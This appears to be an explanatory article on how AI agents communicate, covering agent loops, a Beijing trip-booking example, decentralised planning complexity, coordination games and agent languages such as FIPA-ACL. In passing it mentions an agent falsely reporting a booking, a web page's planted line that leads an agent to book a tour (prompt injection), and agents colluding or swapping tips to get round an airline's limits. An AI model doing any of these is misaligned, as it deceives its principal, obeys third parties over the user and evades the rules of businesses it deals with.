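# Why AI agents need to communicate, how they do it, and what can go wrong

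## What it means for an AI agent to communicate

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Agent communication is the exchange of messages between an agent and people, other agents, or tools such as search engines and databases. Agents already write software, answer customers and arrange travel. Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, reported that Lola can book trips, restaurants and concert tickets.

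### The model, the loop and the context

On its own, a language model takes in text, produces text and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model has no memory between calls. It can write a request to use a tool but cannot carry it out. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out the model's actions, delivers messages and keeps records. Engineers often say, in shorthand, that an agent is a model plus a harness.

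*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which rereads it and chooses its next step. This can repeat hundreds of times. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user, which may be an answer or a question.

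An agent's context is the text that its model can take into account at a given step. Apart from general knowledge left over from training, the agent has only the information in its context. If a traveller tells a colleague about a bad knee but never mentions it to the agent, the agent may book a hotel without a lift. Nor can the agent take account of a changed fare until a tool returns it, or of another agent's discovery until that discovery reaches its context. For an agent, learning a fact about the current job therefore means receiving a message.

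An agent can also lose facts it has been given. Every model has a maximum context length, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall details less accurately as the context grows, well before it reaches that limit. When a conversation gets too long, the harness typically replaces it with a summary, which can leave out a detail that turns out to matter later. If a traveller states a preference at the start of a long job, the agent may have lost it by the end. One remedy is for the agent to keep notes in a file and read them later, which amounts to sending messages to itself.

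### One trip, message by message

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a principal who wants a trip to Beijing as its running example. The example has seven steps. The principal makes the request, and the agent checks the weather online, splits the job into parts, and finds other agents to do them. One of those agents looks up tourist spots, the agents return their results, and the first agent reports to the principal.

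That version skips the awkward part, which is spending the traveller's money. A recent demonstration fills the gap. On 12 November 2026 Mastercard, the travel platform Travelport and two smaller firms announced that an agent had found, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). It was a trial, with no public service yet. Putting the two together, and adding a question that any sensible agent would need to ask, gives this sequence:

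| | Message | Counterpart of the main agent | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Plan me a trip to Beijing" | Traveller | Person |
| 2 | Which dates, and what budget? The traveller answers | Traveller | Person |
| 3 | Weather query and its result | Search engine | Tool |
| 4 | Requests to find sights, a hotel and a flight | Specialist agents | Agent |
| 5 | Their findings | Specialist agents | Agent |
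| 6 | One exact flight at one exact price, for approval | Traveller | Person |
| 7 | Payment and booking | Payment and airline systems | Tool |
| 8 | Report on what the agent booked | Traveller | Person |

The specialist agents also have exchanges that aren't visible to the main agent, such as a lookup in a database of sights. The table leaves out splitting up the job because the main agent does that internally, without any message.

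Message 2 is there because people make vague requests for trips, but airlines need exact details to sell them. *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026), part of a series presented by the consultancy Cognizant, gives the example of a request to book "within company policy", which leaves open whose policy applies and what it restricts. Somebody has to settle that before a booking can go through.

In the November demonstration, messages 6 and 7 depended on each other. The traveller approved a specific booking and price, and Mastercard's system tied that approval to the transaction. If the two had not matched, the payment would have stopped. The agent never saw the card number, which another company stored in its vault, and any further purchase would have needed a new approval. Some companies will not accept message 7 from an agent. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that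 United Airlines has banned agents from booking flights for customers.

Message 8 can be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may write that it has booked the flight, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A traveller who reads only the agent's report cannot tell whether the reservation exists until they get to the airport.

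### Three kinds of counterpart, and a definition

The last column of the table follows Kong and colleagues, who sort communication by whether the other party is a user, another agent, or the "environment", meaning tools, databases and other outside resources. They do this for security reasons, since a careless or malicious user poses different risks from a corrupted database and requires different defences. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, also use the other party as one of five dimensions for sorting nine existing protocols (agreed rules for the form and order of messages).

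These categories are slightly imprecise. A hotel clerk who answers an agent's email is a person but not the user, so "people" is a better heading than "users". Agents and tools can also be hard to tell apart from outside, since a hotel's booking system might have a language model behind it or a plain database. Hugging Face's glossary distinguishes them by whether the system can itself reason and call further tools, but adds that the calling agent need not know how its counterpart works inside.

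Kong and colleagues define agent communication as the exchange of information and coordination of behaviour that an agent carries on with others, through standardised protocols, while it completes a task and returns the result to the user. They then spell out two conditions:

- The exchange must trace back to a task that a user set. One agent may instruct another, as in message 4, so long as a user's request started the chain. Two databases that synchronise overnight do not qualify.
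- At least one party must be an agent. A traveller who looks up fares before writing to the agent is not engaged in agent communication, and neither is a tool that calls another tool.

The definition includes standardised protocols, such as MCP for tools and A2A for other agents, but the conditions do not. The protocols seem best read as typical rather than required, since otherwise an agent's plain email to a hotel would not count as communication.

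Requiring all communication to trace back to a user's task is a bigger restriction. It suits a survey of systems that companies build deliberately, but it excludes messages between agents about topics no user raised, which anyone worried about what agents might organise among themselves will want included. It is also unclear which messages count as tracing back to a task. For example, an agent working on a booking might start swapping tips with other agents on how to get round an airline's limits. That conversation arose from a user's task, but no user asked for it.

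Kong and colleagues give two reasons why agents need to communicate. First, agents are becoming more specialized, while people still give short, general instructions such as "plan a cross-border travel". People dislike extra steps (the survey reports a loss of 10% to 20% of users per step, without citing a source), so the agents have to divide the work among themselves. Second, most multi-agent systems are closed. They use private methods to exchange messages, so an agent in one company's system cannot find or call an agent in another's.

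The argument from specialisation depends on how capable general-purpose agents become. An agent with a search engine can look up sights, weather and hotels by itself, and if such agents keep improving, the need for specialists may shrink. The argument from closed systems seems stronger. The rooms belong to the hotel, so only the hotel can confirm a booking, however capable the traveller's agent becomes.

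### Is communication a precondition of agency?

Some researchers have gone further and made communication part of the definition of an agent. *Software Agents* (Genesereth and Ketchpel, 1994) describes agents as software components that exchange messages with their peers in an expressive common language, though an agent could otherwise be as simple as a subroutine. The claim that something must communicate to be an agent can mean at least three things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

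The strong reading is that nothing counts as a useful agent unless it can take a task and report back. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) presents the best-known opposing view. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in ways that affect what it senses later. Being able to communicate is optional, like being able to learn. The paper accepts that a thermostat meets this definition. It also describes Sumpy, a program that looked after a file system using four sub-agents: one wandered through the files, one compressed them, one made backups, and one put the program to sleep when the computer was busy. The sub-agents exchanged almost no messages, and instead each sensed what the others had sensed or changed.

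Franklin and Graesser note, however, that "agent" has two common uses: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. Thermostats and Sumpy are good counterexamples to the claim that an agent must communicate if "agent" has the first, broader meaning. The claim is much more plausible for an agent that acts on somebody's behalf, because someone has to assign the task and grant permission. A system that served a principal well with no request and no report would be evidence against it. A thermostat comes close, but one could reply that turning the dial is a request and a warm room is a report, and the dispute would then be about what counts as a message. Experiments could settle the narrower question of how many errors principals miss when agents do open-ended tasks and deliver only the finished work, without reports.

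**The middle reading** is that most real tasks need information or permission that others hold. This reading is easier to test, by withholding information from agents and measuring the effect. *AM-Bench* (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with full, ambiguous or missing information, and missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did. When the missing information was a constraint, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke the unstated constraint, and the agents had no sign that anything was wrong.

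An agent that lacks information can ask the user for it. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and measured how much each question to the user recovered. On a set of simulated office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question but asked in only 18% of runs. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that called for information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

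These results show that missing information does damage and that agents are not yet good at recovering it. They do not show that *most* real tasks are like this, because in benchmarks such as *LHAW* the designers chose what to remove. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) found a significant drop in performance when agents had to guide a user who held some of the tools, compared with working alone, but that measures how hard such work is, not how common it is. Better evidence would come from sampling the jobs people really give to agents and counting how many stall for lack of information or permission that only another party has. It would help to count the two separately, because a more capable agent might guess a traveller's budget from past trips but still could not make United accept its booking.

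**The weak reading** is that communication only makes work faster, and that one agent could do everything given enough time. Anthropic's account of context engineering gives this some support. It describes sub-agents that each work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but it also describes a single agent that played Pokémon for thousands of steps by keeping notes. However, Anthropic also reports that teams did substantially better than single agents on complex research, which suggests that communication does more than save time.

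One could separate the two by giving a single agent the team's total computing budget and unlimited time. If it matched the team, the weak reading would hold for that kind of task. The comparison also needs a control group of agents that don't communicate. Sander and colleagues hold that no collective intelligence can arise without communication, but they also point out that asking a small model the same question many times and taking the most common answer can beat a single call to a leading model. The copies exchange nothing in that set-up, so a team must also outperform this kind of voting before its advantage can be attributed to communication.

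Each of the three readings could be right about a different part of the same trip. More agents might do no more than speed up the search for sights and hotels, but the payment needs a permission the agent cannot supply, and without message 1 there is no trip to book. It is still unclear how much of agents' work fits each reading.

### What the trip demands of an agent

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects advanced agents to need to communicate with each other and with people in order to fulfil their roles. It sorts the resulting failures into miscoordination, where agents share a goal and still fail to cooperate; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate in ways that harm others. Better communication should help with miscoordination, but it could make collusion worse. Seven capabilities matter most, and the Beijing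 trip calls on all of them:

- Being understood. "Friday evening" has to mean the same evening in London and Beijing.
- Finding a counterpart. The main agent needs some way to discover that a hotel agent exists and what it can do.
- Handing over work. The flight specialist needs the dates, the budget and a clear idea of when to stop.
- Sharing knowledge. If the flight lands at midnight, whoever is booking the hotel has to hear about it.
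- Asking and reporting. The agent must ask about the budget before it spends anything, and must not report a booking that does not exist.
- Bargaining. The hotel's agent works for the hotel and would like the traveller to pay more.
- Judging whom to believe. A web page about tourist sights may contain a line telling agents to book a particular tour, and an agent that obeys it has fallen for a prompt injection, text in its input that it wrongly treats as an instruction.

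## When a task cannot be done without communication

A team needs messages when one member's best action depends on something that only another member has seen. It is harder to work out how much those messages help and when a team can do without them. Researchers had answered much of this by the early 2000s, with robots and spacecraft in mind.

### One reward, private observations

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It comes from Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, work that dates from 2000. One of their motivating cases is a pair of robots pushing a box. Talking takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so between messages each robot has only its own sensors to go on. The model has seven parts:

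- a set of agents, I = {1, …, n}
- a set of states, S, which are the ways the world can be
- a set of actions for each agent, Aᵢ
- a transition function, T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), which gives the probability that state s turns into s′ when the agents take those actions
- a single reward function, R(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which pays the team as a whole
- a set of observations for each agent, Ωᵢ
- an observation function, O(o₁, …, oₙ | a₁, …, aₙ, s′), which gives the probability that agent 1 observes o₁, agent 2 observes o₂, and so on

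Because there is a single reward, all the agents have the same goal (a later section covers agents with conflicting interests). An agent's local policy gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have made so far, and it cannot depend on what the other agents observed. A joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. The planner must find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. It knows the whole model and writes all the policies together in advance, but the agents cannot share their observations once they have started.

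With one agent, this planning problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve this version, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

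An agent that can make two different observations at each step has 2,046 possible histories over ten steps. If it can also choose between two actions, it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible local policies. A lone agent has just as many policies but doesn't have to search through them, because it can convert its history into probabilities over states and work out the best action from those. In a team, the best action also depends on what the partner will do, which depends on observations the agent hasn't seen. The planner therefore can't choose the best action for each history separately.

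The proof uses a tiling puzzle in which you must decide whether an n-by-n grid can be covered with given types of tile, following rules about which types may sit next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a game for two agents. The environment shows each agent a random square, and each agent names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to one valid tiling, for instance if both agents saw the same square and named different tiles. Neither agent knows which square the other saw, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Deciding whether the team can avoid all losses is therefore as hard as the puzzle, which is NEXP-complete.

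If the agents could tell each other their squares, the game would be trivial. They would only need two tiles compatible with each other and could ignore the rest of the grid.

### What free communication changes

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; work first published in 2002) adds messages to the model and allows each message to carry a penalty. It proves that when messages carry no penalty, are instant and reliable, and can contain everything an agent observes, no policy does better than sharing every observation with every teammate. This holds because an agent that knows all the observations can work out what its teammates would have said under any policy that shares less, and then act as it would have acted under that policy.

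A team that shares everything is in effect one agent with many sensors and many hands, and planning for it drops to PSPACE-complete. The full results depend on what the agents can see:

| | Each agent sees the full state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Pooled observations leave doubt | Nobody observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, or messages at a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
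| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

(P means solvable in polynomial time, and NP means that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Each problem is complete for its class.)

Messages don't change how hard planning is in the outer columns, because the agents there either know everything already or have nothing to tell. In the middle columns, if sending messages carries a penalty, planning is as hard in the worst case as it is without messages, because the planner must also decide what to send and when. The table shows how hard it is to find the best plan, not how well the team performs. Pynadath and Tambe point out that cutting off all of a team's sensors would make planning easier, but would presumably make the results worse.

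Communication between language-model agents isn't free in this sense, because the receiver has to read the text even when sending it takes almost no resources. According to *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent that receives another agent's full context must find the relevant part again within its own budget, while a short message can point straight to that part but may leave out something useful.

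### When a message is worth its price

Suppose agent A sees which of four equally likely states the world is in. Agent B sees nothing and must pick the one of four actions that matches the state. The team scores 1 if B is right and 0 otherwise, and loses 0.3 for each bit A sends.

| Bits sent | Expected payoff before cost | Expected payoff after cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
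| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

With one bit, A can tell B which pair of states to consider, and B guesses within the pair. Splitting the states differently doesn't help, because with two possible messages B can be right in at most two of the four states. With this penalty for communicating, sending one bit gives a worse result than sending nothing, while sending two bits gives a better one.

More generally, sending one bit is worthwhile only if the penalty per bit is below 0.25, whereas sending two is worthwhile whenever it is below 0.375. If the penalty is between 0.25 and 0.375, an agent that considers each bit separately will never send the first one, and the team will miss the benefit of sending both.

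Suppose one agent notices that its team has reached its goal, but the others may not have noticed. Pynadath and Tambe derive an exact criterion for whether it should tell them, but applying it requires adding up rewards over every possible sequence of states and observations, which takes exponentially longer as the number of steps grows. In practice agents need a rule of thumb. In STEAM, an earlier system for agent teams, the agent sends a message if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that the others will otherwise keep working toward the goal, C_mt is the cost if they do, and C_c is the cost of the message. With a 10% chance of a mistake that costs 50, a message is worth sending if it costs less than 5. Pynadath and Tambe find that, compared with the exact criterion, STEAM sends too many messages in a significant range of situations.

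Messages also have to contain the right information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If the two types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. Exchanging these estimates therefore teaches the agents nothing, but they can tell whether the order is correct if they exchange the connector types. In a test built on this idea, combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and passing on the underlying specifications gave it in all 60.

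Asking first can make messages much shorter. If one agent holds a table of 64 yes-or-no entries and doesn't know which one its partner needs, it has to send about 64 bits. If the partner names the entry first, 6 bits for the question and 1 for the answer are enough. Chu and Shen tested this with two small Qwen models and a limit of 64 tokens on delivered messages. Both models got 100 of 100 lookups right when they asked first, and 74 when the table holder sent what fitted. A more compact encoding of the table removed the advantage at this size. With 1,024 entries, the whole encoded table still fitted into a larger message, but the larger Qwen model misread it in 3 of 25 cases until it had more room to reason.

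### Why acknowledgements never settle the matter

All of this assumes that messages arrive. The coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, is about what happens when they might not. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is certain that the other will too.

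General A sends "attack at dawn". A can't rely on B until he knows that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B can't rely on A until he knows that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that, and so on. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that this never ends. Suppose some procedure did guarantee a joint attack, and take the case where it needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the procedure guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack even if it never arrives. So the last message was unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every message, but then B never hears of the plan.

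The generals lack common knowledge, which would mean that both know about the attack, both know that both know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level, and a guaranteed joint attack requires all of them. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that when messages can get lost, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so anyway. Even guaranteed delivery isn't enough if the timing is uncertain. If a message arrives either at once or after one second, each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another second, so the infinitely many levels are never all reached.

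An agent booking a trip can run into the same problem. If one agent is about to buy a non-refundable flight and another a non-refundable hotel room, each purchase makes sense only if the other goes through. Yet real systems coordinate all the time, because they settle for less than the generals demand:

- *High probability.* If each messenger has an independent 10% chance of capture, sending three leaves a 0.1% chance that none gets through. General A then has to attack without confirmation, and accept that risk.
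- *A time window.* The copies of a distributed database usually record a transaction at slightly different moments. They disagree briefly, which is tolerable as long as nobody acts on the difference.
- *A shared clock.* If a message carries the time it was sent, and everyone knows it will arrive within a second, then the fact that it was sent becomes common knowledge once that second is up.

Allowing the generals to attack at different times would not be enough by itself. Halpern and Moses show that, over a channel that can lose messages, no procedure can even guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. For the trip, the easiest fix is probably to book a room that the traveller can cancel, so that a failure to coordinate costs very little.

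### Ways of doing without messages

One argument against communication is that a single agent could replace the team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) argues that a single agent with all the information does at least as well as a team that passes messages. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Because M is produced from C, it cannot contain more information about Y than C does, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the team's messages led to a good answer, the single agent could write the same messages to itself and reach the same answer.

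*PACE* (2026) gives two conditions for this result to hold in experiments. Both sides must have the same total budget for reasoning, and the single agent must not get worse as its context grows. In practice, single agents do get worse as their context grows, so a team may do better. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that split a million-step task into single steps and completed it without an error, which no single agent has come close to doing.

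I think the bigger limitation is in the set-up.

Tran and Kiela's argument assumes an agent that already holds C. In the four-state example, B doesn't know the state until A reports it, however well B reasons. Their result is a good reason not to divide up information that one agent already has, but it doesn't apply when the information starts out with different agents.

Agents can also coordinate through traces they leave in a shared environment, as ants do with scent trails. Biologists call this stigmergy. For language-model agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as examples.

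Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether this works when no prompt mentions other agents. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes, which each agent's instructions presented as part of its own workspace. Two of the agents each held half of the same calculation, and neither could finish without the other's result. Both agents in the pair reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. With private stores, the figure was 0 of 50 both times. An ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting made a large difference. With it, at least one GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note in 50 of 50 runs, compared with 1 of 50 without it.

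So agents can complete a task without addressing messages to each other, or even knowing that the others exist. But they still needed a channel, and whether a note in a shared store counts as a message depends mostly on how we define "message".

Conventions are the remaining alternative. Halpern and Moses mention the red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they belong to the same community. Similarly, drivers who share a rule about which side of the road to use don't need to negotiate with each oncoming driver. But B can't learn from a convention which of four random states has come up. A convention can only give A's two bits a meaning, and the payoffs in that example rested on an unstated assumption that A and B had agreed on a code beforehand.

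### Coordinating without prior agreement

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens without such an agreement. In its game Cat & Dog, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob's task is to guess which it is. The pair gets a reward of 10 for a correct guess and a penalty of 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without penalty, or she can remove the wall for a penalty of 5. She can also end the game for a reward of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

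The light carries the one bit that Bob needs, but "on" could mean either animal. If p is the chance that Bob reads the signal as Alice intended, then having Alice signal and Bob guess scores 20p − 10 on average. Removing the wall always scores 5, so signalling is better only if p is above 0.75. The two possible codes are equally good, so if Alice and Bob haven't agreed on one, p is 0.5.

The researchers compared two types of agent. A text agent receives a description of the game and chooses one move at a time. A code agent writes a program in advance that plays both roles, and the researchers then pair one half of it with half of another agent's program. The prompts explained that partners would be independent and asked for strategies that would work with them. Across nine games, the pairs failed this often:

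| Game | What the pair has to do | Text agents (Grok 4.1 Fast / GPT-5.2) | Code agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Signal an animal, or pay to reveal it | 53% / 9% | 51% |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | Work out a code over ten rounds | 4% / 16% | 39% |
| Ad Hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, with scrambled signals | 8% / 14% | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card through a choice of move | 23% / 10% | 31% |
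| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good codes | 21% / 20% | 3% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that can't hold both for long | 14% / 10% | 18% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel with a one-person gap | 0% / 2% | 17% |
| Matrix Game | Pick a row and column that pay off together | 34% / 22% | 7% |
| Permuted Levers | Pick the same lever under different numberings | 2% / 2% | 12% |

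A failure is a score at or below a threshold set for each game (0 in Cat & Dog). The columns are not directly comparable because each text agent played with a copy of itself, while the code agents' figures come from pairing different models.

Code agents did very well when one model wrote both halves of a program. In Cat & Dog, these programs averaged 9.75, compared with −0.51 when different models wrote the two halves. Many programs matched "cat" with "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, nearly all of the programs happened to use the same alphabetical code, which explains the 3%.

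Text agents made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then used "on" for cat anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

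More capable models were not reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort and removed it 74% of the time at high effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol never got above 11%. Most of the other games used only older models such as GPT-5.2, so the failure rates in the table may not hold for current ones. The agents in these games also couldn't talk, and agents that can talk fail in other ways, as the CooperBench tests discussed later show.

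Hayler and colleagues then added the same short definition of good coordination to the agents' prompts, telling them to avoid any signalling code if an equivalent one would work just as well. In Cat & Dog, text agents from four different developers then scored exactly 5 in every pairing. The definition helped code agents much less, and it made some agents too cautious. In Ad Hoc Conventions, where a pair has ten rounds to settle on a code, Grok 4.1 Fast's average score fell from 95.8 to 50 because it gave up points to reveal the answer in every round. The remedy also still requires communication, because developers must agree on the definition before their agents meet.

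## How agents agree on what a message means

In the four-state example, A's two bits helped B only because the two agents had agreed on a code beforehand. Agents also need to agree on what a sender is doing with the information. An agent can assert that it has booked a hotel room, ask another agent to book one, or promise to book one itself. These messages have much the same content but different consequences. If the trip's main agent mistakes a promise for an assertion, it will tell the traveller that a room is booked when nobody has booked one.

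### Speech acts

Philosophers call these different uses of language speech acts. In *How to Do Things with Words*, lectures published in 1962, J. L. Austin pointed out that people often act by speaking. Someone who says "I resign", for example, resigns by saying it. Austin distinguished the words themselves, the act a speaker performs in saying them (such as a request or a promise), and the effect on the hearer, who may ignore the request or disbelieve the promise. John Searle later developed the theory. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts what language-model agents say in a game of deception into five standard types: assertions, directives (which try to get the hearer to do something), commissives (which commit the speaker), expressives (which report a state of mind) and declarations (which change some official status).

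Which act a speaker performs depends on more than the words. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football match, where the referee saying "foul" makes it a foul, but a player saying it doesn't change the state of the game. Austin explained such cases mainly by convention, whereas Searle put more weight on what speakers believe and intend. The designers of the first major languages for software agents followed Searle, which caused many of the later problems.

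### KQML and FIPA-ACL

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) grew out of a US defence research programme that began in the late 1980s. A KQML message opens with a performative, a label for the kind of act. For example, agent A sends agent B the performative "tell" with the content "raining". KQML treats every agent as a database of facts, so telling means reporting an entry in one's own database and asking means querying someone else's. *CBCL* (2026), which proposes a new formal agent language, notes that communities could add performatives by agreement. In practice, KQML split into dialects, and agents from different projects could not understand one another.

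The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, tried to prevent this with a stricter standard. FIPA began in Switzerland in 1996, and its members included Hewlett-Packard, IBM and BT. Its Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL, has 22 performatives. In its standard for the structure of messages, FIPA (2002) defines 13 fields. A request from the trip's main agent to a hotel's agent could fill them like this:

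| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| performative | Kind of act | request |
| sender | Who is performing the act | trip-agent |
| receiver | Who should get the message | hotel-agent |
| reply-to | Where to send later messages | trip-agent |
| content | What the act is about | reserve one double room for two nights |
| language | Formal language of the content | fipa-sl |
| encoding | How the content is encoded | plain text |
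| ontology | Vocabulary that gives the terms their meaning | hotel-booking |
| protocol | Procedure that the message belongs to | fipa-request |
| conversation-id | Label for the whole exchange | beijing-trip-1 |
| reply-with | Label that the answer must quote | room-1 |
| in-reply-to | Label of the message that this one answers | (empty) |
| reply-by | Deadline for an answer | 18:00 today |

Only the performative is compulsory. Unlike an ordinary data format, FIPA-ACL defines each performative in formal logic. In its library of performatives, FIPA (2002) sets out what must hold before an agent sends a message and what effect the sender wants. If agent i informs agent j that φ is true:

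- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

B stands for belief. Agent i must believe φ, and must not think that j already has a view about φ, whether a firm belief (Bif) or only a leaning (Uif). The aim is for j to believe φ too. If i requests that j perform an action a:

- Precondition: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ Bᵢ Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬Bᵢ Iⱼ Done(a)
- Intended effect: Done(a)

Agent i must believe that j would be the one to perform action a, and must not believe that j already intends to (I stands for intention). FP(a)[i\j] covers any preconditions of a itself that concern i's state of mind. For example, an agent that asks whether it is raining must not already know the answer.

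Neither definition binds the receiver. FIPA notes that the receiver is free to ignore a request, and that whether it believes an assertion depends on how far it trusts the sender. The standard also assumes that senders are sincere, and excludes agents with a reason to be insincere from its scope.

FIPA-ACL has no performative for promising. The closest is "agree", which FIPA defines as informing another agent that one intends to do something once a condition holds. A hotel agent that agrees to hold a room has therefore only reported an intention. If it drops that intention an hour later, its earlier message was still true when sent.

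### The contract net

FIPA warned developers not to rely on these definitions alone. Its message standard calls it "an extremely ambitious undertaking" to use the language without an interaction protocol, which fixes the possible sequences of messages in advance. One of the best-known protocols of this kind is older than either language. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how a network of computers could share out work much as companies put jobs out to tender. The computer with a task acts as its manager, and the others bid to become contractors. Smith's example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic:

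1. *Announcement.* Node 25 has plenty of computing power but no sensors, so it broadcasts a task, which is to collect signals. The message gives node 25's position, the conditions for bidding (a bidder must have a sensor and be in area A), the information that a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. *Bids.* Each eligible node ranks the announcements it has received by distance, because a nearby manager is easier to reach. Shortly before the nearest manager's deadline, it sends that manager a bid. Node 42's bid gives its position and lists three sensors, S1, S2 and T1.
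3. *Award.* Node 25 wants contractors spread across its area with a suitable variety of sensors. It chooses among the bidders on that basis and awards node 42 a contract to use S1 and S2.
4. *Result.* Node 42 sends back what it has found, either in interim reports or in a final one. It can also subcontract part of the work, which makes it a manager in turn.

The manager and the bidding nodes each choose by their own criteria, so no central computer has to decide. Bids are binding, so a node with several open bids may win several contracts at once and have to queue them. Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, but this would have added at least one acknowledgement to every transaction. If no node bids, the manager receives no reason, so it can repeat the announcement and ask nodes to reply at once if they are busy, ineligible or rank other tasks higher.

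The procedure does not depend on what the nodes believe. Node 42's bid counts as an offer because of its place in the procedure, and node 25 can then hold node 42 to it. FIPA later defined performatives for similar steps and illustrated them with an agent trying to buy 50 boxes of plums. But the protocol does not specify the content of messages about plums or sensors, and Smith acknowledged that working this out for each application was the difficult part.

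### Singh's objection

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that FIPA's approach depends on what agents believe, which nobody can observe. Suppose a hotel's agent informs the trip's main agent that only one room is left. To check whether the hotel's agent has followed the standard, you would have to know whether it believes this. Most programs don't contain a list of beliefs, and two programs with identical lists could still behave differently. The hotel is also unlikely to let a customer inspect its code. If a deal goes wrong, a standard is useful only if someone can work out which side broke the standard. FIPA partly conceded the point, acknowledging in its library that it has not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms.

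The definitions also rule out some ordinary messages. Suppose two agents have haggled over a price, and one of them says, "Okay, so the price is $5," to close the deal formally. FIPA's precondition for "inform" forbids this message because both agents already know the price.

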